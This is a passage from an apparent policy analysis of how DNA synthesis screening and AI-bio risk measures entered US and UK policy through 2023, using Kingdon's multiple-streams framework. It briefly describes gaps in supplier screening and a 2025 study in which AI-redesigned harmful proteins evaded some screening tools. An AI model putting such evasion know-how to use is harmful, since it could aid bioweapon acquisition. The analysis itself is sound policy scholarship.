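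Some suppliers were already checking orders when Church wrote his proposal in June 2004. After the attacks of 2001, a young company, Blue Heron, had agreed to try software that compared orders with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins. Church was therefore partly generalising from existing practice. He also wanted a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at different suppliers, exemptions for approved users, and licences for the machines and chemicals used in synthesis. The transcript of the July 2005 meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2005) lists him among the speakers. The board recommended the funding condition seventeen months later.

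Congress had meanwhile passed a cruder measure, a December 2004 law that made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law's definition of the virus arguably covered the related virus used in smallpox vaccine, and DNA suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious felony. This gave them their own reason to want better-designed rules.

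Journalists helped with the softening up. *Your bioweapon is in the mail* (2005) reported a *New Scientist* survey in which 12 of 16 DNA companies replied and only five said they screened every order. In June 2006 the *Guardian* reporter James Randerson used an invented company name to order a fragment of the smallpox genome, delivered to a London house. Morton (2006), in *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears*, noted that the British supplier had not run the order through screening software.

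The smallpox fragment was 78 letters long, while the full genome has about 185,000. The Register's *UK paper buys smallpox online* (2006) mocked this difference in length and quoted the *Guardian*'s concession that an attacker would need good funding, a basic laboratory and staff with doctoral-level training. In *Comments on Mail Ordering Smallpox Genes*, Carlson (2006) thought the story was badly reported and of little use to the debate.

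The emails between Randerson and Endy (2006) show that the reporter had approached Drew Endy, an MIT bioengineer, the month before. They discussed how to alter a sequence to make it harmless. Endy, one of the specialists in Kingdon's policy soup, thus helped prepare the event that publicised the problem. Randerson's purchase, like the MIT classroom exercise of 2023, was better evidence of gaps in screening than of what an untrained attacker could achieve.

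Epstein and colleagues say that the *Guardian* story led to calls for stricter regulation and that suppliers probably took it as a warning about their reputation. That summer, Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium to agree on common practices and lobby for rules they could accept. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

By 4 December 2006, members of the community had drafted a paper together, which Bügl, Danner and colleagues (2008) later made public as *A Practical Perspective on DNA Synthesis and Biological Security*. Its authors included Church, Endy, the founder of Blue Heron, and Scott Steele, whom the 2005 transcript lists under the Department of Justice.

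The advisory board approved its recommendations the same month. Besides the funding condition, it called for repealing the smallpox law and making common screening standards mandatory. But the board acknowledged that scientists had not yet agreed on how to define a dangerous sequence or how best to search for one.

### Why the first guidance was voluntary

An interagency group took up the board's advice in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidance. Officials could revise guidance more easily than a law as the science changed, and they would not have to create a regulator. Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues published *Synthetic Genomics* in October 2007 after a 20-month study. The paper set out alternatives ranging from approved screening software for suppliers to registering or licensing the owners of DNA synthesisers, but recommended none of them.

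The suppliers then argued about cost. A group of German firms drafted a code under which human experts would examine doubtful orders. In 2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method that would automatically compare orders with a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the automatic method would miss too much, and its sponsors withdrew it by September.

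The German group completed its code on 3 November 2009. On 19 November five firms, including both defeated manufacturers, announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and a protocol that also required expert review. The US government published its own draft on 27 November. The ideas had circulated for years before suppliers and officials arrived at similar answers that month.

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) asked suppliers to check both the customer and the order. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) explains the method. The supplier compares each 200-letter stretch of the ordered DNA, and the protein fragments it could encode, with large public databases. If the closest match is unique to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the supplier looks into the customer before filling the order.

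HHS also explained why it had rejected broader screening. Some people had asked for screening to cover dangerous sequences from organisms that were not on the regulated lists, but HHS replied that too little was known about what makes a pathogen harmful to set clear criteria. It left out short single strands of DNA because dangerous agents were harder to build from them and screening would probably burden their makers heavily. But HHS accepted that most suppliers of double-stranded DNA already screened every order, so the rejected options don't explain why the government left the rest of the screening voluntary.

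### How screening measured up in 2010 and in 2023

| Kingdon's criterion | October 2010 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Workable for regulated pathogens and toxins | Workable for shorter sequences, with no complete list of other dangerous ones |
| Fit with specialists' values | General preference for voluntary standards | Voluntary practice well established, and more support for requirements |
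| Tolerable cost | Low for government, acceptable for gene suppliers | Low for government, heavier for suppliers as DNA prices fell |
| Expected public acceptance | Little public attention | Little public attention and no organised public opposition |
| Expected political reception | Advice from a federal board, but no visible sponsor in Congress | A California law, and bills in Congress with sponsors from both parties |

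The technical improvement was incomplete. When HHS asked for comments on its guidance in 2020, respondents broadly agreed that screening should work on stretches of 40 to 50 letters instead of 200. HHS adopted 50 in its draft revision of April 2022 and extended the guidance to RNA and short strands. It also widened the definition of a dangerous sequence to include those from unregulated organisms, which it had called impracticable in 2010. But HHS conceded in the final version of October 2023 that a database of such sequences might not yet exist.

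That draft came out seven months before ChatGPT. The officials who revised the guidance worked from comments made in 2020, and they were responding to horsepox, cheaper synthesis and a decade of experience. Most of the technical preparation for the 2023 funding rule was therefore not a response to the alarm about chatbots.

Screening had arguably become harder to accept on cost. Synthesis kept getting cheaper while expert review did not, so checking took up a growing share of each sale. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes a free screening program, proposed in 2020, that companies could run themselves without showing customers' orders to outsiders. The software was still in testing when the paper was written. Kingdon's cases came from health and transport, where a proposal could cost the Treasury billions.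 Screening was cheap by that standard at both dates, because suppliers and their customers would pay for it.

Values changed more clearly. In a 2010 commentary, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins, welcomed the guidance and argued against calls for more stringent oversight. In 2021 she testified for a Maryland bill that would have required suppliers to obtain certification and fined those that operated without it. Softening up should produce this sort of shift, though one person's testimony doesn't measure the opinion of a field, and DNA technology had changed a lot in eleven years. The Maryland Tech Council opposed the bill, partly by arguing that the matter required federal regulation. That argument may have been a convenient way to defeat a state bill, but it laid little groundwork for opposing a federal rule.

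In 2015 JCVI, the genetics institute founded by J. Craig Venter, reviewed the guidance and found that most suppliers followed it voluntarily. It also observed that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of the customers, so a condition on federal funding would give the remaining suppliers a strong reason to comply. The condition could by then rely on a workable method, and most suppliers would only have had to keep doing what they already did.

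The table shows progress between 2010 and 2023, but hardly any of it happened in 2023. If survival in the policy stream were enough, a government could have adopted the funding condition in about 2016. The criteria explain why screening was available when the White House wanted an answer, but the timing depended on the other two streams.

### Younger proposals

At a CSET webinar in June 2024, the biosecurity analyst Steph Batalis said that some things in the order were "ready to implement" and others needed more research. Screening was in the first group, and another panellist, Sarah Carter, who had co-written the 2015 review, described the years of work behind it. The other proposals related to AI-bio risk were newer, and some were closer to ready than others.

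OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 for dangerous biological knowledge, and Anthropic had spent six months on such testing. The technique was a recombination, since security specialists had long used "red teams" to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. But in October 2023 developers had no common set of questions, no agreed comparison group and no score at which a model counted as dangerous. The order required developers of the largest models to report their test results, although NIST had yet to write the guidelines for testing. Eight months later the CSET panellists were still explaining that studies should compare what people can do with and without AI. Testing in 2023 was roughly where screening had been in 2006, when the advisory board asked for a mandatory standard that did not exist.

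Reporting duties based on training compute were an even newer policy. Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. Companies have to plan and pay for it, so a government can use it to decide who must report before anyone has tested the model. In March 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published a detailed scheme for monitoring large training runs that borrowed from arms control. Officials also had a precedent in the American export controls of October 2022, which used numerical limits on the performance of AI chips.

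The order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both figures were provisional until the Commerce Department issued its own definition. They were easy to administer but only loosely related to biological danger. The drug-discovery software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022 would have fallen far below either figure.

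Compute reporting doesn't fit well with the view that solutions must mature slowly. It went from detailed proposals to a presidential order in less than a year, with very little softening up outside a small circle of AI policy researchers. It probably advanced despite being new because it recombined parts that officials already knew, and because companies only had to provide information, so a badly chosen threshold would do limited harm.

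Controls on biological design tools were the least developed. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, written for a British think tank after the American order, Smith, Rose and colleagues believed that the risks from these tools were increasing rapidly. But they thought the tests used on chatbots were impractical for assessing design tools, and that the risks and remedies were too poorly understood for well-targeted regulation. Because people who want action have little reason to understate how ready their proposals are, this is good evidence that no full regulatory scheme was ready. The paper recommended regular reviews of the scientific literature, research into safeguards and voluntary guidelines. The American order likewise commissioned a study of biological models.

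Age alone did not decide which proposals succeeded. Licensing synthesis machines was as old an idea as screening, since it was in Church's 2004 proposal and among the options of 2007. Yet in 2023 HHS only recommended that makers of benchtop synthesisers sell to legitimate customers and keep track of use. Screening, which most of the regulated firms were already doing, was the older proposal that succeeded.

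### Terrorism, pandemics, AI and China

If solutions exist before problems, their supporters may look for problems to attach them to. Jessica Boscarino called this "problem surfing" in a 2009 study of American environmental groups that wanted sustainable forestry. The groups kept the solution and linked it to different problems as attention moved. Kingdon's framework readily allows for this behaviour. It deals with conditions in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*.

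The arguments for screening did change. The earliest were about terrorism. *What rough beast* describes how the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, led official bodies to reassess the threat from biological weapons, particularly in the hands of groups and individuals. In 2010, HHS still described the aim of its guidance as keeping dangerous material from "individuals with ill intent".

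Pandemics became a more prominent concern after the horsepox experiment of 2018, and much more so after COVID-19. IFP's *Securing benchtop DNA synthesizers* focuses on the risk that someone could deliberately make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. It then gives examples of non-state actors who wanted mass destruction, so the argument about pandemics included the earlier one about terrorism.

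Wheeler and colleagues write that advances in AI then "renewed attention" to DNA synthesis screening. The phrase is accurate, since screening was an old proposal that had reached a new audience. Their free screening program had been under development since 2020.

The most recent argument for screening is competition with China. Mehta and Hopkins note that since 2022, American intelligence agencies have listed China alongside Russia, Iran and North Korea in their annual public assessments of biological weapons threats. They also mention an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, whose discovery led to calls for tighter measures, especially on Chinese suppliers. Screening began as a defence against terrorists, but their case for it is partly commercial. Nearly all companies that sell screening services are American, and Mehta and Hopkins want the government to help them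 export.

This looks a lot like problem surfing, but the evidence is weaker than the sequence suggests. Boscarino followed the same groups over time, whereas here the statements about terrorism came largely from government bodies, and many of those about AI and China came from think tanks and university centres. Different people may have joined the cause, each bringing the threat that worried them most. To show surfing, a researcher would have to check twenty years of one organisation's documents to see whether its stated reasons changed with the news.

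Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, argue that separate sets of actors define problems, develop solutions and work to get them enacted. Political scientists call the people committed to a particular tool an "instrument constituency". The label fits the suppliers and software developers well enough, but Church and Endy helped define both the danger and the solution. In this case, the problem and policy streams therefore shared some of their most active people from the start.

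Supporters of screening have a good reply to the charge of opportunism. A terrorist, an untrained chatbot user and someone with an AI-designed sequence would all need physical material. If they have to buy synthetic DNA, a check at the point of sale is relevant to all of them, so it is reasonable to mention each threat as it becomes more serious. Mehta and Hopkins claim that synthesis remains the key chokepoint, citing a February 2026 article from Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio has committed money to screening, but its article reports on an evaluation of more than 200 other physical chokepoints.

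One test of the reply is whether the measure changed to suit the new threat. A screen that looks for the closest match to a known pathogen could miss an AI-designed sequence that resembles nothing on the list. HHS's shift towards judging sequences by what they do helped address this weakness, but HHS had already made that change in the 2022 draft for other reasons. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and other organisations showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening tools failed to recognise them. They then helped to produce a software patch that caught all but about 3 per cent. The link between AI and screening was therefore technically sound, although the specific work on it came two years after the order had made the connection.

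DNA synthesis is also an imperfect chokepoint. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill disguised orders for material related to the 1918 influenza virus. The industry consortium objected that the suppliers knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and had screened them correctly. Other critics have pointed out for years that there are different ways to obtain a pathogen and that working with one takes skills that are hard to learn from instructions.

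The case for screening depends on the threat. It is strongest for an individual or small group that can't make its own DNA, which was the original concern in 2004 and is close to the one in Biden's order. Screening can't stop a natural pandemic, and it helps prevent laboratory accidents only when a supplier refuses to sell to an unsafe laboratory. A government's weapons programme can avoid screening by making its own DNA or ordering from a supplier the state controls. Concern about Chinese weapons may help a screening bill pass in Washington, but a rule for commercial orders would do little to hinder a state programme.

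## Why the policy window opened in 2023

Specialists had worried about synthetic viruses since 2002, and screening DNA synthesis orders had been workable for years before Biden tied it to research funding in 2023, so neither explains why the window opened that year. Kingdon thought timing depended largely on politics and on short periods when an old proposal had a chance of being adopted.

### The politics stream and the policy window

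Kingdon's politics stream consists mainly of the national mood, organised interests and changes of personnel. By national mood he meant that many people across a country are thinking along similar lines. *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) defines it as the perceived state of public opinion, so politicians who misjudge the public are still responding to the mood in this sense. Organised interests are the companies, professions and campaign groups that can help or block a proposal. Changes of personnel range from a new president to a new agency head.

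All of this follows its own timetable. An election happens on schedule whether or not specialists have finished their proposals. Kingdon also noticed that politicians reach agreement by bargaining, while specialists mostly try to persuade one another.

Brookings counts even small events, such as the appointment of a judge or an argument between parties, as political changes, so an analyst using its standard could find one in almost any year. To make a convincing claim about 2023, the analyst has to name the change and connect it to the people who made the decisions.

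According to Herweg and colleagues, policy windows open in only two of the three streams. A worsening indicator or a crisis can open one in the problem stream, and a change of government or a swing in the national mood can open one in the politics stream. A good proposal in the policy stream can't open a window by itself.

Coupling can also start from either the problem or the solution. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025) uses the usual names for these, "consequential" and "doctrinal" coupling. In consequential coupling, policymakers already see a problem and an entrepreneur attaches a worked-out solution to it. In doctrinal coupling, the entrepreneur starts with a favourite proposal and uses a political moment, such as a change of government, to promote it. A remedy should fit the danger fairly closely if officials started from the problem, whereas one that advocates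 already favoured will probably be older than the problem and may fit it loosely.

Successful coupling only gets a proposal onto the decision agenda. Herweg and colleagues describe a further stage in which an elected politician assembles a majority through concessions and package deals. A president can skip that stage by signing an executive order, but a later president can undo the order just as easily.

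### Three decisions in fifteen weeks

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). The companies agreed to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks when red-teaming major new models, particularly whether a system made it easier to develop, design, acquire or use a weapon (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

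Eight more companies joined on 12 September, with slightly different wording. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) required them to attend to these dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This qualifier was sensible for a company like Adobe, whose image generators can't explain how to grow a virus, but it also let each company decide what was relevant.

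A larger gap in the commitments was that the companies had not explained how test results would affect the decision to release a model, as GovAI, an AI policy research centre, pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. On a literal reading, a company could find that its chatbot helped with a weapon and release it anyway without breaking its promise to test.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. CSET found biological provisions in the order's section on weapons and in the parts on testing AI models, reporting to the government, checking the security of federal data and protecting consumers.

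The screening provisions worked in steps:

1. OSTP had 180 days to write a framework for DNA suppliers. It had to cover which sequences were dangerous, how to check orders and customers, and how to report suspicious orders.
2. Over the same period, NIST was to start working with industry on technical standards and on ways to verify that suppliers met them.
3. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to make buying from compliant suppliers a condition of their grants.
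4. The Department of Homeland Security was to stress-test the screening and report every year on how to improve it.

OSTP published its framework on 29 April 2024, within two days of the deadline. The rule pressured suppliers only through their federally funded customers. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that about 75 per cent of American life-sciences research has federal funding. CSET expected the rule to cover most biological research but to miss a lone attacker without a federal grant. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since a supplier that starts screening to keep its university customers will probably screen everyone else's orders too. But an attacker could still look for a supplier that didn't need those customers, and the fear about chatbots was largely about lone attackers.

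For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order also set a compute threshold for reporting that was a thousand times lower than the general one. Such data consists of strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. Models trained on it are usually much smaller than the leading chatbots, so a single threshold set for chatbots would have missed them.

Companies above either threshold had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model, and their test results. Until NIST wrote its testing guidelines, those results had to cover any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

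CSET took the lower threshold to mean more oversight for biological models than for general ones. At first, the threshold probably led to very little oversight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, estimated in January 2024 that a protein model from a Chinese team had exceeded the threshold about sixfold, but most well-known design tools were below it.

The third decision was an international declaration on AI, which 28 countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed on 1 November at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration contained no measure against biological attack. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies supported government testing of new models before release, including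 testing for national security risks.

The British focus on biology predated Biden's order, so it was not a response to it. Sunak announced the summit in June, and in September his officials named AI-assisted biological attack as one of its subjects.

### A window for AI, with biology inside it

Some of the usual signs of a political window were missing in 2023. The United States had the same president as the year before, and the main change of personnel was that Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in January. This made it harder for Biden to pass laws and gave him more reason to act by executive order. Britain changed more, as Sunak became prime minister in October 2022 and created a department for science and technology in February 2023.

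In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2023, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 38 per cent in December 2022. The question was not about weapons, so this shift in public mood could explain why politicians wanted to act on AI but not why they focused on biological risks.

Some evidence suggests that politicians follow the public on AI. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million tweets about AI from the public with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. Congress tended to follow when the public paid more attention to AI in general or to its economic effects, but not when the public discussed its ethical and social risks. Schiff cautions that his method provides only suggestive evidence of causation. His data also end three years before ChatGPT's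 release and don't cover the White House.

Organised interests offered unusually little resistance. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House in May 2023. Later that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators he would support licensing for the most powerful models. Biden's order left out licences, which other companies disliked, but included tests that leading companies had already promised to run and a screening rule that the larger DNA suppliers could accept.

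AI was also not yet firmly partisan. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators around the start of 2022 and followed several AI bills through the legislatures. They found broad support from both parties, partly because neither had an established position to defend. Only 129 legislative offices answered, about 2 per cent of those invited, so the survey is weak evidence about politicians in general and weaker still about federal politics in 2023. Jacobson and colleagues also see signs that cooperation between the parties became harder after 2022.

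Jacobson and colleagues' idea of "subsystem shopping" may help explain why biological risk gained attention among the many worries about AI, though they did not study biological risk. When a new issue has no settled home, advocates can attach it to whichever established policy area has the most favorable politics. Biological weapons belong to national security, where both parties like to look serious, while AI's effects on policing or hiring raise older party disputes.

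The window therefore opened mainly for AI. ChatGPT and the public reaction to it made presidents and prime ministers want an AI policy, and biology then got a place in that policy. By September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the companies' promises as a bridge to government action and confirmed that an executive order was being prepared. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) notes that in American politics, people tend to rush to attach their own proposals to a major bill once it looks likely to pass. An executive order in preparation gives them a similar opportunity.

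The biological measures seem to have reached that window by different routes.

| Measure | Age of the remedy in 2023 | Where coupling probably started |
|---|---|---|
| Company testing, July commitments | Months, for biological tests of chatbots | The problem |
| Funding condition on DNA purchases, October order | Almost 17 years | The solution |
| Lower compute threshold for biological models, October order | Months | The problem |
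| Bletchley Declaration | No remedy specific to biology | No biological solution to couple |

The entry for the funding condition is the most debatable. Officials worried about chatbots could have looked for a physical chokepoint and found that screening had already been proposed, which would count as starting from the problem. The proposal's age doesn't rule this out, because officials would have found an existing proposal either way. The loose fit between the rule and the problem is better evidence that the solution came first, since officials who started with the untrained attacker would probably not have chosen a rule for people with federal grants. But legal convenience could also explain the choice, because a president can set conditions on grants without asking Congress.

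### The argument, premise by premise

Put as an argument, the multiple-streams explanation of 2023 looks something like this:

1. Senior officials had come to see AI-assisted biological attack as a problem they should act on.
2. Specialists had a remedy ready that they thought would work.
3. Politics favoured action, or at least made it cheap.
4. Someone joined the remedy to the problem while politics was favourable.
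5. If any one of these had been missing, governments would not have acted as they did.

Without the last premise, the others only describe 2023. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, reads Kingdon this way, treating a recognised problem, an available solution and political opportunity as necessary conditions. Testing the argument therefore means asking what would have happened without each of them.

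Good evidence that officials recognised the problem would show their concern before they decided anything, in documents other than the decisions themselves. There is some evidence of this kind. Eshoo's letter dates from 2022, Amodei testified that officials found Anthropic's private briefings disquieting, and the July commitments came three months before the order. None of it directly shows what was discussed inside the White House.

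Without concern about AI bioweapons, Biden would almost certainly still have signed an AI order, because most of it dealt with other subjects such as fraud, civil rights and jobs. The health department would still have published its voluntary screening guidance in October 2023. Screening might even have become a condition of federal funding by another route. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy on risky pathogen research that also relied on the terms of federal funding, and it did not arise mainly from concern about AI. That concern probably explains why the screening rule came in October 2023 and in an order on AI, but it is less clear that the rule depended on it.

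The executive order allows a rough comparison between threats, because it set a purchasing rule only for biology and called for a study of chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. The president, the public mood and the AI systems were the same for all four, and the best-known demonstration of AI designing something deadly involved chemical weapons. But biology was the only one that already had a solution ready to adopt.

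The White House's choice of biology is probably the best evidence for any of the premises, but it has another possible explanation. Governments already controlled nuclear material and many of the ingredients of chemical weapons by law, while synthetic DNA had no comparable control. The White House may therefore have chosen biology because the gap was larger there, not because a solution was ready. Either reason would have led to the same order, and the two are hard to separate because specialists had spent two decades developing screening in response to that gap.

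**Receptive politics.** Members of Congress introduced screening bills in the same week as the July commitments. They were considering much the same problem and remedy as the White House, but the bills did not advance. This fits the premise that a policy window requires receptive politics, though it may show only that a president can act alone. Congress was also unusually disorderly, and the House had no speaker for most of October.

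Politics less easily explains why earlier presidents didn't act. Government agencies routinely attach conditions to research grants, so Bush, Obama and Trump could each have adopted the advisory board's 2006 advice without a new law. No powerful lobby opposed it, and the public had no strong opinion. If politics made the difference in 2023, it can't have done so by removing an obstacle. A president now wanted an ambitious AI policy and his staff needed measures to put in it, which is a narrower and more believable explanation than "politics aligned".

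The Bletchley summit depended even more on one politician. Without Sunak, there would probably have been no such meeting in 2023. Cairney and Zahariadis observe that Kingdon's framework looks less suited to Britain, where a single party can dominate Parliament. A prime minister doesn't even need Parliament to host a summit.

In a weak sense, someone must have joined the streams, because somebody had to write the screening provisions. The stronger claim is that a particular person or group was necessary. To support it, a researcher would need drafts of the order, its writers' emails, or interviews with them. The public record shows that outside advocates recommended screening to the White House, but officials there and in the health department had been working on it since before ChatGPT's release, so they could have joined the streams themselves.

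A ready remedy probably shaped what Biden did about biology, and his wish for an AI policy probably determined when he acted. The evidence does not show that each condition was strictly necessary.

### Mehta and Hopkins's account

Mehta and Hopkins apply Kingdon's framework only to screening. They argue that reconstructed pathogens, COVID-19 and the prospect of AI-enabled weapons led people to recognise the gaps in screening. Solutions matured as voluntary industry practice gave way to federal guidance and executive orders. Political conditions became favourable, in their view, because of new intelligence assessments, a bipartisan commission on biodefence, two government biodefence documents and the industry's willingness to accept regulation.

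Mehta and Hopkins then take the rapid growth in government activity on screening as evidence that a window had opened. This is circular if the window is also supposed to explain the activity. The same problem arises with the National Biodefense Strategy of 2022 and the Pentagon's Biodefense Posture Review of August 2023, which they cite as favourable political conditions and also count as policy actions. They also list executive orders among the maturing solutions, although these orders are part of what the framework should explain.

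The intelligence assessments are better evidence because they are separate from screening policy. Mehta and Hopkins report that in 2021 the Director of National Intelligence stated publicly for the first time that North Korea had developed and produced biological weapons agents. The timing fits a rise in concern, but state programmes are a weak reason for a rule on commercial DNA orders, so the assessments may only have made biological weapons a more serious subject in Washington.

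Mehta and Hopkins discuss Kingdon's theory in only one paragraph, and they use it to explain several years of momentum under two presidents. They don't claim to explain the October 2023 executive order specifically.

Their position as advocates matters more for this judgement than for their dates. Both work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which advocates mandatory screening and also publishes guidance to help suppliers comply with the federal framework. Their article ends by urging the government to act while the window is open. People who want a law have a reason to describe the moment as favourable and brief, because it encourages others to hurry. However, the article also lists many obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and staff cuts at the health department. Its claim that the industry's support depends on the details of a law is important to their case, but it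 relies on confidential conversations with industry leaders, which readers can't check.

### Were the streams independent?

Kingdon's account of timing depends on the three streams running largely separately. If they do, it is partly luck when all three are favourable at once. DeLeo and colleagues note in their guide to the framework that this assumption gets more scholarly attention than any other.

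In 2023 the same people and organisations were active in all three streams. Anthropic warned officials and senators about biological risk, ran the kind of tests it wanted governments to require, and signed the White House commitments. OpenAI published evidence on GPT-4's dangers, hired experts to test for them, and sent its chief executive to tell Congress what rules it would accept. The Johns Hopkins biosecurity center warns about engineered pathogens, and develops and lobbies for screening proposals. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, co-wrote the paper about students and chatbots, which recommended screening all synthetic DNA. He had also co-founded SecureDNA, which offers suppliers free screening software.

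The warning about DNA orders and the remedy for them did not develop independently. This doesn't need a cynical explanation, since someone who believes that the orders are dangerous will naturally both warn about them and build a way to check them.

Scholars have made the same objection in general terms. *Interest groups in multiple streams* argues that confining interest groups to the politics stream can leave an analysis incomplete. Mucciaroni goes further, suggesting that the subjects that reach the agenda may be precisely those whose advocates worked to align the streams. Experts design proposals with politicians' goals in mind, and a worsening problem makes a proposal more attractive. Even Cairney and Zahariadis, who are sympathetic to the framework, write that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers know a solution exists. If so, the long preparation of screening could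 have helped keep AI-bio risk on the agenda.

Herweg and colleagues reply that independence is a conceptual device, so the streams need only flow "as if" they were independent. An analyst can then study how a problem gained attention separately from how a solution developed, even when some of the same people worked on both. This approach is easier to defend here than Mukherjee and Howlett's division by groups of people, because the groups overlapped so much.

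The reply is adequate for sorting evidence. It is less useful for explaining timing, because a device for organising a story can't show that the streams met by chance. They could have met by chance only if some of the important developments really had separate causes.

The pandemic, the health department's draft guidance of April 2022 and the release of ChatGPT largely had separate causes, so most of the important developments up to the end of 2022 can fairly be described as independent. That description fits poorly from the spring of 2023, because advocates and companies were by then carrying the same arguments from one stream to the next.

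Dolan's version of Kingdon's framework fits this record better. In *Multiple Partial Couplings in the Multiple Streams Framework* (2021), she argues from a study of climate adaptation policy that entrepreneurs can join the streams through several partial couplings. In June 2023, the MIT paper linked the fear of chatbots to DNA screening when no government decision was expected. In July, the White House and the companies linked the same fear to a political opportunity but left out DNA screening. Biden's order brought all three together in October. Much of the joining had happened by then, and some of the people who had done it later called 2023 a window.

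## What policy entrepreneurs did, and how to tell whether they mattered

In Kingdon's theory, a problem, a solution and a political opportunity rarely come together unless someone joins them. Kingdon called that person a policy entrepreneur. Many people were doing this sort of work on AI-bio risk in 2022 and 2023, but it is hard to tell which of them changed what governments did.

### Who counts as an entrepreneur

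For Kingdon, policy entrepreneurs are people who put their own time, effort, good name or money behind a proposal because they expect some return later. They can be politicians, officials, campaigners or researchers. The return may be a policy they believe in, but Kingdon also counted career advancement and the enjoyment of taking part, so self-interest doesn't disqualify anyone. Mintrom (2019), in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*, adds that entrepreneurs promote innovations, meaning policies that are new to a jurisdiction or go well beyond what it already has.

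Policy entrepreneurs are defined by what they do, not by their job titles, so other roles are easy to mistake for theirs. A lobbyist speaks for a client or employer, often to prevent a change. An expert adviser answers officials' questions and has no particular stake in what they decide. An elected sponsor introduces a bill that someone else may have drafted, and may do nothing more to promote it. Any of these people, or a member of a president's staff, can become a policy entrepreneur by pushing a particular proposal for a long time and making personal sacrifices for it. Mintrom cites Thomas Kalil, a senior White House adviser under Clinton and Obama who described himself as a policy entrepreneur.

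Several of the main candidates for policy entrepreneur here are organisations, which fit the concept less easily. Stone (2019), in *Transnational Policy Entrepreneurs and the Cultivation of Influence*, observes that a focus on individuals can make the entrepreneur look too "heroic". Mintrom accepts an organisation as an entrepreneur if it consistently trains and supports staff who promote new policies.

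Kingdon thought successful entrepreneurs have three qualities. They have a claim to be heard, because they are experts, speak for other people or hold a position of authority. They have political connections or negotiating skill. They are also persistent, which he considered probably the most important quality, since many people have expertise or connections but few keep going for years.

In a 2009 article, Mintrom and Phillipa Norman described four activities instead. Entrepreneurs show social acuity, which means understanding a political setting and what the people in it want. They define problems in a way that draws attention to their proposal. They build teams, and they lead by example, for instance by trying an idea themselves before asking a government to adopt it.

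Both lists are more useful for describing entrepreneurs than for ruling anyone out. Mintrom himself says that an entrepreneur's skills would serve any professional well. The definition's more demanding requirements are a specific proposal and repeated effort to promote it, so those are the ones to check.

### Legislators

Anna Eshoo has the earliest claim to being a policy entrepreneur on this issue. According to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI*, she wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House science office on 18 October 2022, a week before she announced the letter. She warned that someone could easily redirect AI models that design medicines to design lethal molecules. The drug-discovery researchers had reported almost exactly this seven months earlier, so their experiment probably influenced her.

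Eshoo had already written to the same two offices about Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released publicly in August 2022. In that letter, archived by Vote Smart, she urged officials to consider export controls and asked for a briefing on any further powers they might need. In October she referred back to it and extended her complaint about unsafe releases to biology, though her concern was still with AI models rather than orders for DNA.

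Eshoo fits the definition of a policy entrepreneur fairly well, though her two letters alone would not be enough. In July 2023 she introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act with Senator Ed Markey, and in September 2025, after she had retired from Congress, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) announced that she was joining it. She had represented part of Silicon Valley since 1993 and had been the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee, so she had a claim to be heard on both technology and health.

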